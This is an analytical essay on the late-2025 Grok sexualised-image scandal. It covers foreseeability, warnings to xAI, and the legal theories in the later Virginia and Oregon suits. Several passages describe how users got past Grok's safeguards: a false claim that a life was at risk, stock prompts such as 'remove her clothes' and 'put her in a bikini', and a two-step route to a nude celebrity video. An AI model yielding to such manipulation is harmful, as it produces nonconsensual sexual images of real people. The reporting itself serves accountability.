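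Publicity and threats also worked partly through Grok's design, because they probably led xAI to add the restrictions that reduced the number of images. xAI acted first on X, where European platform rules applied. That is consistent with a response to enforcement, but @Grok was also where the scandal was most visible and so the obvious place to start anyway.

This evidence reasonably supports the attorneys general's claim that Grok made the images easy to create, and whether Grok refused requests was the most important part of that ease. Charging users reduced the number of public images, and making @Grok refuse requests changed what the remaining users could get. Neither change shows that ease alone started the craze, which also needed Musk's posts and a large audience.

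It also helps explain why the attorneys general demanded that xAI do more than "merely place NCII creation behind a paywall". By the time they wrote, xAI had already done more on X, where its 14 January block also applied to subscribers. It had not done so on the app and website, where its next barrier was a paywall, added two months after the letter.

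## Whether the misuse was "entirely predictable"

xAI brought in its main restriction on @Grok about three weeks after it had opened image editing to everyone on X. It could have done so before the launch if it had expected people to use the editor on photographs of women who had not agreed. Two of the attorneys general who led the joint letter said that xAI should have expected exactly that.

### What Jackson and Sunday said

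"The use of this tool to harass and demean women was entirely predictable," Jeff Jackson said in the North Carolina Department of Justice's press release of 23 January. The phrase "entirely predictable" does not appear in the passages of the joint letter that CNHI, Kelley Drye and Social Media Today quote. The closest remark there is that states and industry had worked "for several years" to curtail nudify tools, which implies that anyone building an image model in 2025 knew what some people would do with it.

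In a press release, Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday called the users' behaviour "all too predictable" and said that xAI should have dealt with it before releasing the feature. "You shouldn't wait for a car crash to put up guardrails," he said. The comparison is a good one, because an engineer who puts a barrier on a sharp bend only needs to know that drivers sometimes leave the road at similar bends, not who will crash there or when. If anything, Sunday understated the case against xAI, since people had already misused Grok in this way by December 2025.

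"Predictable" could mean any of three things here:

- xAI foresaw the misuse and went ahead anyway.
- A reasonable company would have foreseen it, whether or not xAI did.
- The misuse looks obvious now that it has happened.

Most disasters look obvious afterwards, so looking obvious in hindsight doesn't by itself mean anyone was at fault. Foreseeable misuse, which also matters in law, is misuse that a reasonable maker would have expected before release. Sunday was clearly accusing xAI of ignoring foreseeable misuse, and Jackson probably was too. To show that xAI itself foresaw the misuse, they would have needed evidence of what people inside the company knew.

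### The warnings of 2024 and spring 2025

In late January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread from the message board 4chan to X, where one post drew more than 47 million views before it was removed. People in a Telegram group had been sharing ways to get around the safeguards on Microsoft's image generators. Microsoft responded by changing the model behind one of those generators, Designer, and X blocked searches for Swift's name for two days.

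Grok could not make pictures until that August, so xAI was not to blame for the Swift fakes. But X's staff had to deal with them, and the whole industry could see that people would use an ordinary image generator to make sexual fakes of a real woman. 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) places the later craze in a "years-long legacy" of abuse on the platform. Swift is one of the most famous women in the world, though, so her case gave less reason to expect that strangers would do the same to a student who had posted a picture of herself in a bar.

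Grok's image generator drew complaints as soon as it arrived. Gachie (2025), in *Kenyans on X raise alarm after users use Grok AI chatbot*, cites an August 2024 report that pictures X users said they had made with it included nudity and swastikas. One user posted a picture of two women in lingerie, supposedly obtained by telling Grok that someone's life was at risk. Musk replied that xAI was doing its best to train Grok to be "truthful, but also kind and funny". The picture was AI-generated and apparently showed nobody real, but Musk had seen a user claim to have persuaded Grok to ignore its limits.

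The events of spring 2025 were much closer to the later craze. A woman asked people on X to edit the sunglasses out of her photograph, and according to Gachie, a man replied by asking Grok to remove her clothes as well. Others made similar requests. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, alerted the news site 404 Media. On 6 May, Maiberg (2025) reported in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X* that a user only had to reply "remove her clothes" to a woman's photograph for Grok to post a picture of her in a bikini or lingerie below it.

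Grok refused to make people entirely nude. In one thread, after editing a woman's photograph to show her in her underwear, it replied that making her entirely nude could violate her privacy and consent.

Maiberg thought most nudify apps were more exploitative than Grok because they produced full nudes of anyone. But he called Grok's version "particularly bad" because it was so accessible, worked on photographs people had posted publicly, and often put the result beneath the original. Eight months later, the attorneys general gave much the same reasons for singling out Grok.

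Newcombe reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* that only dozens of users seemed to be doing this, and that the practice had apparently caught on first in Kenya. When the South African activist Phumzile Van Damme asked Grok to explain itself, it replied that the incident "highlights a gap in our safeguards" and promised a review of xAI's policies. This was hardly an admission by the company, since chatbots will apologize for almost anything.

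Grok's change in behaviour is better evidence that xAI had noticed. After Maiberg's report, Grok began answering such requests with "I can't help with that", according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. Somebody at xAI had presumably read the complaints and changed something. The fix either didn't last or covered too few wordings. Siddiqui and colleagues report that in June an X post about Grok undressing or editing photographs of real women drew more than 27 million views. By the end of the year, the prompt "put her in a bikini" worked for anyone who typed it.

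### The coalition's letter of August 2025

The next warnings followed the launch of Grok Imagine and its Spicy setting on 4 August. The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025) describes a reporter's first attempt with the tool. The reporter asked for pictures of Swift at the Coachella festival, picked one that showed her clothed, and chose Spicy to turn it into a video. The video showed her tearing off most of her clothes, although the reporter had not asked for nudity.

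Some safeguards worked in the same test. Typed requests for nude pictures produced blank squares, and when the reporter applied Spicy to pictures of children, Grok added only ordinary movement. xAI had evidently expected some users to ask for nudes and for sexual videos of children, and had blocked both. But it had not blocked users from generating a nude celebrity in two permitted steps. The Verge called the feature "a lawsuit waiting to happen".

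RAINN, the largest American organisation working against sexual violence, predicted abuse in the headline *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*, but the article was mostly about the Take It Down Act and did not describe how the abuse would happen.

Fifteen consumer, privacy and child-safety groups led by the Consumer Federation of America made the most specific forecast on 14 August, in a letter asking state and federal authorities to investigate Grok Imagine. The groups argued that xAI was knowingly facilitating images of a kind that 38 states had outlawed, and that people could use the videos for blackmail. They also said xAI had probably trained its models on photographs of people without their consent, and complained that the design of the age check nudged users into claiming to be adults.

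The groups knew that Spicy was unavailable in Grok Imagine for uploaded photographs of real people. But they wrote that xAI could lift this limit at any time with a minor change, and that doing so "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". They added that X and Musk had a "penchant" for removing safeguards in the name of free speech, and cited a study of hate speech on X under his ownership.

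So they were predicting both that xAI might well remove the protection for real photographs and that a flood of fakes would follow if it did.

### How closely events matched the forecast

| | Forecast of August 2025 | Events from late December |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Real photographs that users upload | Real photographs, many already on X |
| Tool | Spicy, in Grok Imagine | Mainly the @Grok account on X |
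| Result | Nude or sexual videos | Mostly still pictures, often of women in bikinis |
| Change by xAI | Lifting a limit on Spicy | Opening image editing to everyone on X |
| Amount | "A torrent" | Millions of sexualised images in under two weeks |

The coalition was right on the most important point, that the protection for real photographs was preventing a great deal of abuse. It was also right about xAI, which did make it much easier to alter real people's photographs. Within days, users were making sexual fakes of those people in enormous numbers.

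But the coalition's August warning was about Spicy, and the craze didn't depend on that tool. DW dates the deluge of complaints to late December, when the "Edit image" button arrived on X. The coalition also didn't mention public replies, although Maiberg had described them three months earlier. Still, xAI could hardly use these gaps as an excuse, because the coalition had warned it about the same kind of misuse.

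The restrictions on Grok's website may not have lasted either. By January, WIRED's testers could use free accounts there to remove clothing from people in photographs. Nobody outside xAI knows when that became possible, or whether the company had decided to allow it.

Ben Winters used the word "foreseeable" in the Consumer Federation of America's second letter, on 5 January. He was right if he meant that people would sexualise photographs of real people, but less so if he meant that this would become a craze on X.

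Later accounts of these warnings are also sharper. Deepfake Watch reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog that signed the August letter, says it warned xAI that month that Grok was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be exploited". *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos* (Vicens and Satter, 2026) quotes an expert who recalls warning of a nudification tool "waiting to be weaponised". Neither phrase is in the coalition's letter, though the Midas Project may have used one of them elsewhere. People tend to remember their predictions as clearer than they were, so the dated letter is safer evidence.

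### What people inside X and xAI knew

The best evidence of what xAI knew comes from former employees, since press reports and open letters show only what it could have known. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the company's AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Staff grew more worried as Grok gained tools that made it easy to sexualise a real person's photograph.

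They also had a technical reason to worry. X usually caught child sexual abuse material by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal images. A picture that Grok had just made would not be in the database, so the filter might not detect it, and Grok was about to add a large number of new pictures to X.

It is less clear who received these warnings. Two of the people said X's safety teams had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. The job of xAI's AI safety team included preventing disasters such as users building cyberweapons. For most of 2025 the team had two or three members, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving.

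BOOM's *Look What You Made Me Do (Cover by Grok xAI)* relays a CNN report that Musk told xAI staff at a meeting some weeks before the scandal that he was unhappy about restrictions on the image generator. BOOM then writes that "the restrictions came off", but doesn't specify which ones. The three departures came at around the same time as the meeting, and may or may not have been connected to it. The meeting suggests that Musk knew Grok had limits on images and found them irritating, but it doesn't show that he knew what would happen without them.

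In Futurism's *Grok's Populi*, former workers who trained Grok describe seeing users' sexual requests, including some for abuse images of children. "That's a lot of people looking for that kind of thing," one of them said. Futurism also reports that xAI sent no reports of AI-generated abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for 2024, when the centre received 67,000 reports involving generative AI. OpenAI and Anthropic did send reports. Grok could make images for less than five months of that year, so xAI may have had little to report, but it may also have made little effort to find such material.

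Most of this testimony is anonymous, and former employees may have grievances. The warnings that Siddiqui and colleagues describe also concerned children and celebrities, whereas most of the people in January's pictures were probably neither. Even so, the testimony fits the public record. xAI had written a rule against pornographic likenesses of real people, and in August it had not let users apply Spicy to uploaded photographs, which suggests that it had foreseen this kind of misuse.

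A class action filed the same day as the joint letter alleges that xAI "knew the danger" to women and girls and chose to profit from it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). At least some people at the company probably did know the danger, but it is still unknown whether anyone who could have delayed the December launch expected what followed.

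### Hindsight, scale and other image editors

Calling a disaster predictable after it has happened invites the charge of hindsight. Warnings that predate the disaster only partly answer that charge, because large companies receive many warnings and people later remember the one that came true. The coalition's letter covered at least half a dozen complaints, and an xAI official who read it in August might reasonably have thought the age check more urgent than the sentence about a torrent.

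Hindsight can make a forecast look better than it was, but the reports of May 2025 are harder to dismiss in this way because Koltai and Maiberg described misuse that was already happening. Users were making similar requests to the same account, and it was answering them with the same kind of public replies. Oddly, Jackson's press release doesn't mention those reports, although they are the best evidence for his remark.

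Nobody, however, predicted millions of images. Users could already undress women with @Grok in May, but only dozens of them seemed to be doing so. The jump to millions of images required free editing for everyone on X, users copying one another and, probably, Musk posting an image of himself in a bikini, which no watchdog had listed as a risk. "Entirely" is therefore too strong if Jackson meant the scale of the misuse as well as its nature.

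xAI was better placed than anyone to guess at the size, however. Within days of Grok Imagine's launch in August, Musk announced that people had already made more than 34 million images with it, The Verge reported. If only one in a hundred had been a sexual picture of someone who had not agreed, that would have been 340,000 of them. The real proportion is unknown, but xAI did not need it to see that a small rate of misuse would produce a very large number of victims.

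xAI didn't need to expect millions of cases to have a good reason for a safeguard at launch. If in December it had expected only a few hundred women a month to find edited images undressing them beneath their own photographs, that would still have been a good reason to make Grok refuse, as it apparently had for a while in May. Grok would also have refused some harmless edits. The scale of the craze does affect how much harm xAI is answerable for.

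The third objection is that people foreseeably misuse every image editor. They were making fake nudes with Photoshop long before Grok existed, and nobody thinks Adobe should have kept it off the market. This is quite a strong objection to Jackson's exact words. Misuse of Google's and OpenAI's image tools is predictable too, so predictability alone is no reason to write to xAI first.

Rival AI companies had acted on that prediction, though. The biggest typically placed strict limits on creating and editing images to prevent abuse material and fakes of celebrities, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told them that Grok was "completely unlike" any other image-altering service in how it worked. When most of an industry takes precautions against something, one company can't easily argue that a reasonable maker would not have thought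 of it. But David Evan Harris, a Berkeley professor who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told them that companies were now dropping such limits more widely as they competed for users.

xAI also had a kind of warning that Adobe never gets, because Grok posted the results on xAI's own network, where journalists wrote about them. From May onwards xAI was dealing with known misuse of its own product, which is a better reason for singling it out than the general truth that people misuse image editors.

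### What the attorneys general did with the warning

The coalition sent its August letter to the attorneys general of all 50 states and the District of Columbia, the 93 US Attorneys' Offices and the Federal Trade Commission, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Elon Musk’s Grok AI Tool* (2025). The recipients included 32 of the 35 offices that wrote to xAI in January, all but those of the three territories. The groups had offered to supply further evidence and technical analysis.

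No state announced an investigation into Grok until California did five months later, when the pictures were widespread on X. The Consumer Federation of America renewed its request on 5 January, writing again to every attorney general, along with the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the Department of Justice. "If this does not lead to regulatory action, what will?" Winters asked, noting that regulators in India, Canada, Britain and elsewhere in Europe had already begun to act.

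Some offices may have looked into the complaint quietly, since an attorney general need not announce an inquiry. Many were also busy with two sets of letters they sent later that August, one about chatbots' conversations with children and the other about deepfake intimate images. Jackson took part in both efforts, but only the letters about children went to xAI. Each set had more than 40 signatories, so both were probably well under way before the coalition wrote.

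Sunday's remark about waiting for a car crash therefore partly applies to the attorneys general who sent the joint letter. Their delay doesn't excuse xAI, which owned the product and could change it in an afternoon, while they could only ask questions or begin a slow legal process. But asking earlier would have been useful, because a subpoena in the autumn of 2025 could have required xAI to hand over its internal warnings and explain its plans for real people's photographs before it opened image editing to everyone on X.

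## How the argument from design stands in law

A plaintiff in court has to tie each complaint to a particular law and prove everything that law requires, whereas in January the attorneys general only had to be persuasive. On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon, which had signed the letter, sued under their consumer protection statutes.

| Point in the letter | Closest legal claim | What a plaintiff would have to prove |
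|---|---|---|
| Grok promoted NCII | Deceptive or unfair practice | The company misled consumers, or did them serious harm they could not avoid |
| Grok made NCII easy to create | Design defect | The danger was foreseeable and a safer design was workable |
| xAI is a market leader | None | Size is not part of either claim |
| xAI connected Grok to X | Design defect, and a reply to Section 230 | The company itself made and published the pictures |
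| Users and other tools share the blame | Usually a defence | xAI's own conduct still broke the law |

### Laws against intimate images

Congress wrote the Take It Down Act with pictures like these in mind. Its ban on knowingly sharing intimate images covers a "digital forgery", a fake that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real photograph. If the fake shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove, among other things, that publishing it caused harm or was meant to.

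The difficulty is that the Act borrows its definition of "intimate" from an earlier federal statute, which is limited to exposed genitals and certain other parts of the body, sexual fluids and sexually explicit conduct. A picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini shows none of these, however humiliating she finds it. But the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), filed in its March suit against xAI, describes users asking for a "transparent bikini", which could well produce a picture that the Act covers.

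Prosecutors would also have to show that xAI acted knowingly. @Grok posted thousands of pictures an hour, and presumably nobody at the company reviewed most of them beforehand. The user who asked for a picture knew much more about it, but Grok posted it. The Act fits a person who uploads a fake better than a company whose software makes and posts one on request.

The Act's 48-hour removal duty, enforceable since 19 May 2026, also requires a platform to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The same definition of "intimate" applies, so X has no duty under the Act to remove an ordinary bikini picture. The duty falls on services that mainly host what their users post, which plainly includes X but may not include Grok's own app, where people made the most explicit material. Only the Federal Trade Commission can enforce the duty, so the attorneys general could not sue under it.

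State laws on intimate images have similar limits. In his announcement of 16 January, California Attorney General Bonta complained that Grok was putting women and children in "suggestive and sexually explicit scenarios". But his cease-and-desist demands covered only "digitized sexually explicit material" and, for minors, real or simulated sexual conduct. The California statute he cited for adults applies only to depictions of nudity or sexual conduct. Bonta could therefore complain about bikini pictures of adults but could not easily use that law to order xAI to stop making them.

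Bonta also widened the demands by telling xAI to stop "facilitating or aiding and abetting" the creation of explicit material, which addresses a possible defence that users make the pictures. In the letter, he also invoked California's unfair competition law, which allows the state to treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice. This still requires a breach of the other law, so it doesn't solve the bikini problem by itself.

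### Grok as a defective product

Ashley St. Clair's lawyers avoided the definition of "intimate" by attacking Grok's design. They sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January, according to *Filed* (2026), a post by her law firm, C.A. Goldberg, and the case moved to federal court almost immediately. St. Clair alleges that users found photographs of her at 14, fully clothed, and that Grok undressed her in those too, KTVZ reported. Her complaint calls Grok a public nuisance and, as quoted in The Verge, "unreasonably dangerous as designed".

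The argument from design comes from product liability, the law that lets people sue a manufacturer when a defective product, such as a ladder that collapses, injures them. In many American courts, the plaintiff must show that the design carried a foreseeable risk of harm, that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced that risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without the alternative. The plaintiff must also show that the defect caused her injury.

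The attorneys general's argument fits this test fairly well. The warnings of 2025 help show that the risk was foreseeable, as does the longer history of deepfakes. Baldocchi writes in *Defective by Design?* that people began making nonconsensual images of women almost as soon as the technology became public in 2017. The rivals' refusals in the Reuters tests are evidence that a safer design was possible.

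xAI's own restriction of 14 January looks like even better evidence, because it was a safer design of Grok itself. But federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that a product was defective, since companies might then be afraid to fix anything. The plaintiff can bring up the repair if the company denies that a safer design was feasible. Grok's refusals in May 2025 don't have this problem, because they came before the January pictures.

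xAI could argue that Grok is a service, or a form of speech, and so not a product at all. Character.AI, another chatbot company, tried something similar in a case about a teenager's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the product liability claims go ahead where they concerned the design of the app, though judges elsewhere need not follow that ruling. xAI could also say that its users caused the harm. This is a weaker defence than it sounds, because a maker can remain responsible for misuse it should have foreseen.

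The type of injury may be the bigger obstacle. Judges developed product liability mostly for bodily injury and property damage. St. Clair describes a loss of privacy and dignity, and courts are often reluctant to award product liability damages for that when nobody has been physically hurt.

### The fight over where to sue

As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a court deciding whether Grok was defective. The rulings in the private suits mostly concerned where the cases should be heard and whether they could continue.

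On the day St. Clair's case reached federal court, xAI sued her in Texas for $75,000. It argued that by accepting its terms of service she had agreed to bring any dispute to the courts of Tarrant County. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports that in July a federal judge in New York refused to delay the transfer to Texas of a suit over nude pictures made with Grok. The report doesn't name the plaintiff, but the details match St. Clair's case.

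xAI had less luck in California. Four people are suing it under pseudonyms in a federal court in San José, in a proposed class action that KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* (2026) describes in detail. Three of them used X and found altered pictures of themselves there in the first days of January. xAI said that each had twice clicked a "Got it" button on a notice about its terms and had gone on using X. Their lawyers replied that the company had not shown which plaintiff saw which screen. One had opened his account in 2009, when the terms contained no clause binding users to later changes.

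X's terms send disputes to a federal district in northern Texas that doesn't include its headquarters, a choice that Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, called "a form of judge shopping". In September the California judge declined to pause or move the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. xAI had also tried to make the plaintiffs reveal their names, but the judge ruled that their fear of retaliation was reasonable, Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports.

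The fourth plaintiff apparently never used X. According to the court filings, police arrested her father on charges involving child sexual abuse material, and she alleges that he had used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor. Nobody posted those pictures on X, so her case depends on what Grok would generate, and the attorneys general's point about the social network doesn't help her.

Other suits also concern children. In March three plaintiffs, two of them still minors according to their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), sued xAI over abuse images made from pictures of them. Mealey's *Minors Sue XAI Over Grok’s Alleged Creation Of Illegal Nude Images* (2026) reports that they relied on laws against such material and on California's unfair competition law. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a proposed class action that goes further and alleges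 that xAI trained Grok on abuse images. If that were proved, the company would have possessed and used the images, which is much worse than failing to block them.

A state has an advantage over all these plaintiffs. It hasn't accepted xAI's terms of service, so xAI can't easily use those terms to send a state's enforcement suit to Texas.

### Deceptive and unfair practices

Consumer protection statutes usually forbid businesses to mislead customers, and many also forbid businesses to treat them unfairly. To prove deception, a plaintiff generally has to show that the business made a false or misleading statement, or left out something important, and that this could affect what a reasonable customer does. Under the Maryland law that Baltimore's ordinance follows, the city doesn't have to prove that anyone was fooled.

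A practice can be unfair even if no one made a false statement. Under the federal test that Maryland courts look to, a practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The City of Baltimore argues that people cannot avoid Grok's harm because it can make pictures of them without their notice or participation. That is persuasive, but a court would still have to weigh the benefits, including all the harmless edits. It might also ask whether a woman who has never used X or Grok counts as a consumer of either.

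Baltimore put both theories in one claim. The city lists Grok's editing tools, Spicy mode and the paywall as unfair design choices, and alleges that the companies' rules and public statements were false. It points to X's "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and its rule against sharing intimate pictures without consent. It also quotes Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, who told the US Senate in written testimony in January 2024 that the policy could cover computer-generated images.

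Some of the city's other evidence of deception is weaker. The complaint attributes to the companies a promise that Spicy mode "does not support uploading photos of real people", but the footnote cites a website outside xAI's usual addresses. Baltimore would have to prove that xAI was responsible for the site. The city also treats @Grok's post about "lapses in safeguards" as an admission by the companies, although a chatbot wrote it.

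The company's own account posted most of the January pictures. This weakens one defense the companies could raise, that a rule is not a guarantee and a company isn't lying about its rule when somebody breaks it. That defense would be good if other people had posted the pictures and X had missed some of them.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A person defamed in a post on X can therefore usually sue only whoever wrote it. The protection does not cover information the service itself provides, and the statute counts as a provider anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

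Suppose a man uses a nudify app to make a fake nude of a colleague and uploads it to X. Section 230 would probably protect X from a suit by the colleague, because X is only hosting his picture. If he instead asks @Grok for the same picture, he supplies a sentence and perhaps the photograph, while xAI's model generates the nude body and xAI's account posts the result. St. Clair's lawyers make this argument when they write that "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation."

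xAI's best reply is that Grok is a neutral tool. The user chose the victim and the bikini, the reply would go, and Grok carried out the instruction much as a photo filter would. Musk's remark that Grok makes images "only according to user requests" could easily become this defence. It has some force, because courts have protected services that merely give users tools for making their own content. But a filter adjusts a picture that already exists, while Grok had to invent what the woman looked like under her dress. Even if the user is partly responsible for the picture, the words "in whole or in part" leave room for xAI to be responsible too.

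The link to X helps the attorneys general most here, because on X the company both made the pictures and published them. The letter's claim that xAI was "unique" in doing both doesn't affect how Section 230 applies.

Claims about a company's own promises are also safer than claims about its product's design. In 2024 a federal appeals court whose region includes Oregon ruled on Yolo, an anonymous messaging app that had promised to unmask and ban bullies. The court let users sue over the broken promise but threw out their claim that the app's design was defective, because that claim would have held Yolo responsible for messages other people wrote. A design claim against Grok should do better than the one against Yolo, since xAI's model makes the pictures, but a claim about promises is still safer.

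Virginia has a favourable ruling of its own. Its previous attorney general, Jason Miyares, sued TikTok in January 2025, alleging that the company had designed the app to addict teenagers. That October, Judge Richard Campbell of the Richmond City Circuit Court refused to dismiss any of the state's claims and held that Section 230 did not bar them, according to the Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General Miyares' Suit Against TikTok Moves Forward*. Insurance Journal reports that the First Amendment did not bar them either. Virginia has brought its Grok case in the same court under the same statute. The TikTok ruling doesn't bind a judge in the Grok case, and Campbell decided only that Virginia had alleged enough to continue.

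### The First Amendment

xAI has already presented itself in court as a defender of free speech. When it sued in April to stop Colorado's AI law, it called the law an attempt to "embed the State's preferred views" in AI systems, Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026) reports. Musk's side also had a success in California, where a judge struck down a law on election deepfakes. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, X and the other challengers had argued that the law chilled political speech and also conflicted with Section 230.

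A fake picture can be protected expression. A cartoonist may draw a senator in a bikini to make a point about vanity, and someone who uses Grok to make the same joke has a reasonable claim to the same protection. A law against every bikini edit of a real person would forbid that joke. Abuse images of real children are not protected, and several appeals courts have said the same of abuse images made by altering a photograph of an identifiable child. The law on fake nudes of private adults is less settled, although some state supreme courts have upheld laws against sharing real ones.

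Minnesota's new law is the closest test of the argument from design. xAI sued to block it, but Judge Donovan Frank refused on 4 September, even though the Trump administration's Justice Department had supported the company, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law banning sexually* (2026). The law stayed in force while the case continued, and the judge did not decide whether it was constitutional. xAI had also weakened its request by waiting, and Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) describes the judge asking why the company had taken three months to sue over something so urgent. But Techdirt agreed with xAI that the law had real problems, because Minnesota had not tailored it narrowly to nudify apps.

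Virginia and Oregon can largely avoid this dispute if they focus on deception claims. The First Amendment doesn't protect false or misleading commercial claims, so a state can punish a company for misdescribing a product even if the product makes lawful pictures. An order to redesign Grok would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, particularly if it also stopped users from making satire.

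### Virginia's suit

SpaceX told investors that Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, had notified the companies on 19 October of a possible suit over how they described Grok's abilities and the limits of its safeguards, according to the Free Press Journal's *Virginia & Oregon Sue Elon Musk's Companies Over Alleged Grok AI Image-Generation* (2026). Jones then sued SpaceX, X and the two companies that had been xAI.

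*States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) quotes the complaint at length. Jones accuses the companies of having "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" and marketed a mode "built to produce nudity" to push Grok to tens of millions of new users. This passage leads to his line that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". He also cites the system prompt that told Grok to assume good intent.

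Jones alleges that the companies violated the law by "misrepresenting that they implemented and enforced safeguards" to protect consumers from sexualised images. This is probably because the Virginia Consumer Protection Act lists forbidden practices, most of them kinds of deception, and has no general ban on unfair ones. Designing a chatbot badly doesn't violate the Act unless the state can connect the design to something the companies said or hid.

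Jones's most specific example is what X said in January about its block on revealing edits. He calls statements of this kind "false, deceptive or misleading", partly because the standalone app and the website could still make such edits.

This example helps the state a lot because X had promised to stop revealing edits, including bikinis. Jones only has to compare that promise with what Grok did, so it doesn't matter whether a bikini picture is "intimate" under any criminal law.

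It also has two weaknesses: X's announcement was only about @Grok, and @Grok did largely stop making bikini pictures. The companies can say that the statement was true and that they promised nothing about the app. Jones would have to argue that an ordinary reader took the announcement to mean Grok had been fixed. That is plausible, since few people follow the differences between an account, a tab and an app, but it is harder to prove than a plain lie. @Grok's leotard and swimsuit pictures may be better evidence, because they came from the account that X said it had fixed.

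The other weakness is timing. @Grok made most of the pictures before 14 January, so the announcement can't have misled anyone about the worst two weeks. For that period Jones needs older statements, such as the policies on exploitation and non-consensual nudity, but those are vaguer, and many of the bikini pictures didn't clearly contradict them.

Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each "willful violation", with the number to be proved at trial. It also wants an order against further violations and the surrender of any profits from the violations. The total penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. Ten misleading statements would cost the companies $25,000, a trivial sum for SpaceX. If the court counted a million misled Virginians, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. Under the Virginia statute, continuing after a formal notice from the attorney general can be evidence of wilfulness.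 The October notice may therefore help prove that any violations since then were wilful, but it won't help much with the companies' conduct in January.

### Oregon's suit and the company's answer

Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, made a broader claim. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Oregon accuses the companies of misrepresenting Grok's safety, failing to disclose known risks and using "unconscionable" practices. The accusation of unconscionable practices gives the state more room to attack the design itself. Oregon seeks more than $1 million in total, without naming a figure for penalties, and wants a jury trial.

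Oregon is also more specific about what was missing. It alleges that Grok lacked adequate pre-release testing by people trying to break it, filters on requests and pictures, outside evaluations, and effective monitoring of the tricks people used to get past its limits. A jury could check each of these against the company's records. The announcement, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026), quotes Rayfield as saying that SpaceX had "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards".

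One statistic that Oregon treats as evidence of poor safeguards is weaker than it looks. xAI and X together sent 116,850 reports of suspected child exploitation to the national clearing house in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, a rise of 88%. But the reports cover suspected exploitation generally, and a company also sends more of them when it looks harder, which X had good reason to do after the scandal.

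SpaceXSI answered both suits with one statement that called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and again blamed users. It said its software screens every request before making a picture and checks every picture afterwards. The company has also sued users. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the first such case, against a South Carolina man in July, and *Virginia, Oregon attorneys general lodge suits over Grok images* (So, 2026) counts at least three by November.

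The statement conflicts directly with Oregon's allegation about filters, unless the company added them later. It is otherwise carefully worded. It refers to "explicit" images of real people and to Grok Imagine, and the passages Silverman quotes don't mention @Grok's bikini edits. It may also weaken a Section 230 defence, because a company that checks every picture before anyone sees it is harder to describe as the provider of a neutral tool. If the claim about checking is untrue, the states could add it to their list of misleading statements.

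### What the states kept from the letter

Jones and Rayfield kept the argument about promotion. Both complaints mention Spicy mode, and Virginia's also cites xAI's early boast about answering "spicy questions". They changed the argument about ease ("the click of a button") into one about missing safeguards, which is easier to prove because a court can examine whether a company filtered requests and whether its competitors did.

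The attorneys general reversed the concession about other AI tools. Virginia argues that most major developers avoid sexualised images, and uses this as evidence against xAI. The concession about users now appears mostly in xAI's defence, which repeats the letter's phrase "bad actors".

Oregon's complaint still uses the link to X to show scale. Citing SpaceX's filings, Oregon says that X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users, and that about 117 million of them had used Grok's AI features. Neither Rankin nor Silverman reports a claim that xAI was unique among AI labs, and the states don't need to make that claim.

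The claim that xAI leads the market is gone, and Virginia now says nearly the opposite, calling Grok a "lagging product". The change makes sense because market leadership was a reason for xAI to set an example, while falling behind gives it a motive to remove safeguards.

The biggest addition is deception, which was barely in the letter. In January the attorneys general complained that xAI had been open about Grok's sexual abilities and used them as selling points. In November the states argued that the companies had also hidden how unsafe Grok was. A company can do both, but its lawyers can ask how anyone could have been misled about a chatbot famous for having fewer limits. The states' best answer is to point to people who used X for other reasons. A woman who joined to talk about music had no reason to study Grok's advertising, and might well have believed X's rule against intimate pictures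 made without consent.

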